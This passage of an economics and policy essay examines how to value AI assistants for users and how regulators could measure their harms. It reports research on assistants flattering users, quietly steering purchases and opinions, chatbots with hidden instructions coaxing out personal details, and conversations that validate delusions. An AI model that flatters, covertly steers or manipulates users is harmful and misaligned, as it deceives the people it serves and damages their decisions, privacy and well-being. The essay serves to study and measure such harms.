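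| Compared with | Worth to her | Her gain or loss today | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $0 | +$37 | Is she better off having it? |
| Last year's version | $38 | −$1 | Has her deal got worse? |
| Paid version, ignoring its price | $52 | −$15 | How far is she behind subscribers? |
| Paid version, after paying $20 | $32 | +$5 | Is she right not to upgrade? |
| A more competitive market | $39.50 | −$2.50 | Has weak competition cost her anything? |

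The Stanford survey uses the first comparison, which will show a gain for almost anyone who keeps using an assistant. The comparison with the paid version, minus its price, has a similar bias. A user who understands both plans and picks the free one must prefer it at those prices, so a loss will appear only if she has misjudged the plans or cannot afford $20. Even if a provider made its free plan worse to sell upgrades, this comparison might still show a gain.

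Last year's version is a better baseline for detecting a decline. But if this year's answers were worth $45 to her, that comparison would show a $4 gain even if she would have gained more with competition.

The losses in the table also overlap. The ads account for part of both the $1 she has lost since last year and the $2.50 she has lost to weak competition, so adding the two would count some of the harm twice.

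### What users have already subtracted

The figures so far assume that the user knows what the assistant costs her. When she says she would give it up for $37, she has already allowed for the ads that annoy her and the mistakes she has caught. Only costs that she misses or underestimates remain to be subtracted, and benefits that she misses should be added:

actual value = stated WTA − overlooked costs + overlooked benefits

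The next table sorts her costs this way, again with invented monthly figures. Each cost is relative to having no assistant, because her $37 is also relative to that baseline.

| Harm | Full cost | Already in her answer | Left to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ads | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| Degraded quality (wrong answers) | $4.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Sycophancy | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Commercial steering | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
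| Privacy loss | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $14.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |

The assistant is therefore worth $30 a month to her. Subtracting the full $14 would give $23 and count $7 of harm twice.

Researchers have some evidence about which column each harm belongs in. Steering goes almost entirely in the last column, because few of the book buyers that Salvi and colleagues studied could tell which books a chatbot was promoting. Flattery belongs in both columns, because some of the Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied caught ChatGPT flattering them. A user may also notice flattery but wrongly think it has no effect on her. Even visible ads can do unnoticed harm if they distract people more than they realise.

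A missed opportunity doesn't belong in this table. If a better model would have given her answers worth another $5, she is $5 worse off than she could be, but she hasn't overestimated the assistant she has.

Overlooked benefits are just as hard to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that respondents may forget the AI built into search results and customer service, which would make their answers too low. They also say their study is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out effects such as digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

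### Why the average can hide the losers

The Stanford survey's mean WTA was $124.50 a month, far above its median of $11.48. This is partly because the 12% of respondents who refused $500 account for about $60 of the mean (0.12 × $500).

Suppose every user suffered an overlooked harm of $12 a month. It would exceed the stated value of the tools for about half of users, who would be better off without them. But the national loss would be

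$12 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $16.6 billion a year

The total would fall by less than a tenth, to about $156 billion. If each user instead lost 9.6% of the value she put on the tools, nobody would be worse off than without them, but the national loss would be the same, so the total doesn't show which of the two happened.

The real pattern is probably somewhere between them. Frequent users value AI more and have more conversations in which it could flatter or steer them. But an occasional user can lose a lot from one bad answer about her pension.

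*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of an AI assistant that helps people choose products. In some markets, shoppers as a group are better off with the assistant than without it, but some of those who switch products because of it are worse off. A regulator would therefore need to know how gains and losses vary between users, particularly if the losers are poorer or younger than the winners.

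### Harm that is rare and severe

Very rare harm barely affects the mean and doesn't affect the median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant contributes to the death of one user in a million each year, and that a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. Among 115 million users, that is about 115 deaths a year, at a cost of $1.15 billion. This cost works out to 83 cents per user per month and lowers the national total by 0.7%. A survey of 1,908 people would have about one chance in 500 of including any of the victims, and they could not report the harm after their deaths.

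A regulator rarely has to choose between keeping assistants as they are and banning them. It can therefore consider safeguards even if economists reply that society accepts rare deaths from other useful products, such as cars. If a safeguard would prevent half of the deaths linked to assistants, the regulator should compare its cost with the $575 million benefit. The $172 billion matters only if the safeguard makes the tools less useful.

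Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often severe harm may occur, from an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About 0.076% of the conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 48,000 of the second.

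The number of people harmed could be much smaller, since one person may have many such conversations. It could also be larger, because people who act on bad advice and regret it may never tell the assistant. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to undermine the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The average risk across all conversations would therefore fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if Claude became no safer.

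### Do the harms reinforce one another?

Adding the harms also assumes that each is equally large whether or not the others are present. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe how this assumption could fail. An agreeable assistant encourages a user to come back and confide in it, and what she reveals then makes her easier to manipulate. They present this as a mechanism to test, since no study has shown the whole sequence.

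The evidence that flattery builds trust is mixed. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering assistant, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. They were also more inclined to act on their assistant's advice than people who used a neutral one. But feeling understood is different from trust. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports a small experiment in which five days of friendly chat made AI seem more empathetic but no more trustworthy than five days of writing a journal.

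The evidence that warmth increases disclosure is stronger. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to ones with hidden instructions to collect personal details. Chatbots that also offered empathy and validation were especially effective at collecting them, and people found these chatbots almost as unthreatening as the ordinary ones. Wang (2026), in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, found that a very empathetic reply led people describing a legal dispute to share more private details that were irrelevant to the case, but no more of the facts it required. Wang's evidence is weaker because the dispute was fictional and the empathetic reply also invited people to say more.

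*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Over that time, they felt closer to the AI, revealed more to it and became more willing to take its advice. The three trends could have a common cause, such as growing familiarity, so they don't show that closeness led to disclosure or that disclosure led people to follow advice.

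Disclosure may also lead to more flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user increased its excessive agreement by 45%. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that personal revelations early in a conversation could change whether a model later accepted or challenged the user's account. Four turns after the conversation had returned to everyday matters, the typical effect was still 58% of its original size. The users in this second study were simulated, so it shows a change in the models' behavior but not harm to people.

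The final link, from trust and disclosure to easier steering, has the weakest support. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided on a budget for flood barriers after an assistant argued against the experts' advice. People who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but a warm tone and references to their background did not affect persuasion by raising trust. The neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and personal references each made it less persuasive, but using both restored much of the lost persuasiveness, so adding their separate effects would have wrongly predicted the combined effect.

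*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also found only a small effect. The experiment gave 3,160 people a general assistant for everyday tasks, with four weeks to get used to it. For some, the assistant then argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time.

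The assistant had few opportunities to persuade, since 40% of its targets never saw it mention the subject. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations for them. But the result may not apply to shopping, where users raise the subject themselves. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that quietly favoured it, views moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered book buyers in a single session, so steering can work without weeks of flattery.

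An economist therefore has no good reason to add an extra amount for the whole chain, but particular pairs of harms may still reinforce each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which two distortions of an AI agent's purchases together reduce buyers' gains by more than the sum of their separate effects. The additional loss was about 20% of what buyers gained without either distortion.

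Researchers could test flattery and steering in the same way, with four groups of shoppers who get flattery, steering, both or neither. If flattery alone cost them $1, steering alone $3 and both together $6, the interaction would be the extra $2. Such experiments are expensive because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### One total, several indicators or a trigger for inquiry

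A single money figure still has uses, such as awarding damages or comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit. It also requires the analyst to state how much privacy is worth relative to accuracy, which a list of separate results does not.

A total can look much more certain than it is. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts a dollar figure on what users lose when a company that owns an AI model gives rivals' products worse access to it. For Google's services, its three scenarios use losses of $5, $9 and $13 per user a year. Multiplied by about 5 billion users, these become $25 billion, $45 billion and $65 billion a year. The paper describes its per-user figures as "judgment-based rather than estimated", so the totals are no better supported than those judgments.

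The OECD's *Summary of Discussion on the Roundtable on Quality Considerations* (2020) records a 2018 meeting where competition authorities discussed using separate indicators instead of one figure. Spain suggested tracking the data users provide, the time they spend, the number of ads and the price of premium versions. The chairman replied that such measures are hard to weigh against each other, for example when deciding how much more privacy would make up for less competition.

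One measure can represent several if they rise and fall together. In a merger case, Israel judged the quality of commercial television by how much channels invested in programmes, because investment was closely related to ratings and to how few repeats the channels showed. Assistants have no equivalent measure. In the broadcasters' test, for example, assistants with similar accuracy differed widely in their sourcing.

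The UK's competition authority set a precedent for publishing indicators when it required banks to publish how willing customers were to recommend them, and to share the underlying data so that others could build comparison services. That measure would work badly for assistants, because an assistant could raise its score by flattering users. Any published indicator also gives providers a reason to improve what it covers and neglect the rest.

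Having several indicators increases the risk of false alarms. If a regulator tests eight independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A regulator who could act on any one indicator would often act on results that were due to chance. Thresholds would be safer if they triggered an inquiry rather than a penalty, and if the same result were required twice in a row. If the tests are independent, requiring a second result would cut the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25% for each indicator. For severe harm, people could die while the regulator waits for a second result, so a lower threshold makes sense.

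Thresholds do not require a price for each harm, and they let providers know in advance what will attract attention. But a provider can stay just below them. If an inquiry starts only when accuracy falls by three points in a quarter, a provider could let it fall by two points every quarter, or eight in a year. Auditors should therefore also compare the assistant with a version from a year earlier.

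### A workable set of indicators

Some indicators would have to cover long-term effects. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares the available methods. Controlled trials can show causes, but typically last only weeks and include only people willing to take part. Field studies can follow many users for longer but can't establish causes, and providers hold most of the data. Simulated users are cheap, but their behaviour can become unrealistic.

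To measure flattery, a regulator could combine an automated test with ratings from people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for the ratings, and people who used it clearly distinguished strongly flattering chatbots from milder ones. The regulator should report the questionnaire's three components separately, because one was associated with lower trust and another with higher trust.

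The following set uses tests that researchers have already run or could run with the designs described earlier.

| Item | Measure | Data source | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Accuracy of the current and year-old free versions on new questions, graded blind | Versions kept by the provider, checked through volunteers' accounts | Short questions miss faults in long conversations |
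| Advertising | Ads per 100 conversations, by income group, and messages users give up to avoid ads | Simulated accounts and randomised offers | More ads may also pay for a better service |
| Sycophancy | Change in answers when users state opposite leanings, plus people's ratings | Controlled queries and a user panel | Raters miss subtle one-sidedness |
| Commercial steering | Change in recommendations when a seller buys ads | Randomised ad purchases | Misses favouritism towards the provider's own products |
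| Privacy | Companies that receive chat text or identifiers, and how long providers keep chats | Browser and app traffic, plus inspections | Traffic tests can't follow data inside a company |
| Well-being and skills | Loneliness, and performance without the assistant, after several months | Randomised trials | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Severe harm | Rate of conversations with signs of delusion or crisis, by subject | Provider's logs, with human checks on a sample | Detector errors, and no proof of cause |
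| Value to users | Median WTA and its spread, for each assistant and user group | Real offers of payment | Leaves out harm that users overlook |

In some countries, a regulator could use its existing powers to obtain the internal data, but it would have to pay for the trials or require providers to run them. Running the trials every year or two would be enough to check the cheaper indicators. If a flattery score rose but people in the trials were no worse off, the regulator could replace that score or raise its threshold.
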